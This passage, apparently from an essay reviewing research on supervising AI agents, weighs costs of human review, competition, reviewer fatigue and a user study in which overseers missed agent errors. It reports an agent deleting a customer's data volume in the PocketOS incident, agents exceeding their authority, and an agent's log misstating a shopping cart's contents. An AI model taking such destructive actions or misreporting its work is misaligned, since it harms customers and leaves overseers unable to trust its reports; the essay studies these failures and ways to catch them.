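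Rare, severe losses are a further reason to keep human review. The earlier rule for when review pays compares averages, so it can miss the risk that a single loss ruins a firm. Suppose an agent takes 20,000 actions a year, review costs $5 per action, and one action in a million causes a $3 million loss. Reviewing everything costs $100,000 a year and prevents an average loss of at most $60,000, so the rule favours dropping review. But without review, a firm with $1 million in reserve would have a 2% chance of ruin each year, or about 18% over ten years. A large company could absorb the loss and a small one might insure against it, but an insurer would want a record of how often agents cause such losses, and few such records exist yet.

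Competition gives companies a reason to drop human review. Reviewing every action adds wages and delay, so rivals that skip it can charge less. One Reddit user in Mittal and colleagues' sample complained that supervising an agent took several times longer than doing the work himself. Adoption can also be quick where agents fit into existing work. Mittal and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of its coding agent, in which the share of interactions where people handed over a whole task rose from 27% to 39% in seven months of 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor counter that careless companies can lose out in the market, as Uber and Cruise did when they gave up on driverless taxis after serious accidents while Waymo grew. That seems right for harm as visible as a car crash. It is less reassuring for bookkeeping, where a careless firm may win customers years before anyone finds its errors.

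Falling error rates also weaken the case for review, because each hour of checking then finds fewer errors. There is some sign of progress in Mittal and colleagues' data, where complaints about ignored instructions and plans fell from 31% to 21% of all reported failures in 18 months. That share may have fallen partly because other complaints rose, and in Zhang and colleagues' tests, the combinations that finished more tasks were no better at staying within their authority. But those tests compared four models available at the same time, so they don't show whether the next generation will do better.

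The best reply, I think the evidence suggests, is that institutions can control agents without reviewing each result.

Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point, and recommend methods from computer security such as giving a system only the access its task needs. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway gave its customers two days to undo a deletion, rather than assigning a person to approve deletions. An organisation that learns from accidents like this can review less of an agent's work and still be safer than before. But nobody can undo an email that a customer has read, and a two-day window doesn't help with an error that takes a month to discover.

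### When reviewers stop looking

The institutional argument also assumes that human review works. Mitchell and colleagues argue that it gets worse with use, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them, and asks for approval so often that people begin to approve without reading. They also do less of the underlying work, so they lose the skill needed to spot a mistake. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation, in which operators become less prepared for a system's rare failures as it does more by itself.

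This position paper's evidence ranges in quality from decades of research on automation to developers' own accounts of boredom and early studies of people writing essays with AI. It makes a good case that human review can deteriorate, but doesn't establish how fast this happens with agents.

Even fresh reviewers miss a lot. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), twelve employees of a technology company supervised an agent that used a web browser. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and the participant and agent together got it wrong in ten of twelve attempts. In another task, a participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, but the cart held two.

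The researchers then designed a clearer display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve people found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. The study was too small to rule out a modest gain in accuracy.

Less careful review can outweigh an improvement in the agent. Suppose an agent gets 20 results in 1,000 wrong and its reviewer catches 80% of them, so four errors get through. A year later the agent is wrong half as often, but the reviewer has come to trust it and catches only 30% of its errors, so seven get through. The company would see fewer rejected results, just as it would if the agent had improved and the reviewer had stayed as careful as before.

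Mitchell and colleagues suggest telling the difference by planting known errors among the agent's results. With 20 planted errors a month, a reviewer who catches 80% should find about 16 and one who catches 30% about six. They also recommend breaks, regular practice without AI, and having reviewers write down their own answer before they see the agent's. All of this takes time, and they acknowledge that planting errors is a form of workplace surveillance.

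Companies could also ask for approval only for actions that nobody can undo. This would ease the fatigue, but the agent or the software around it would have to recognise those actions. The PocketOS agent's command identified the volume only by a string of letters and numbers. A reviewer would have seen that the command would delete a volume, but would have had to look up which one.
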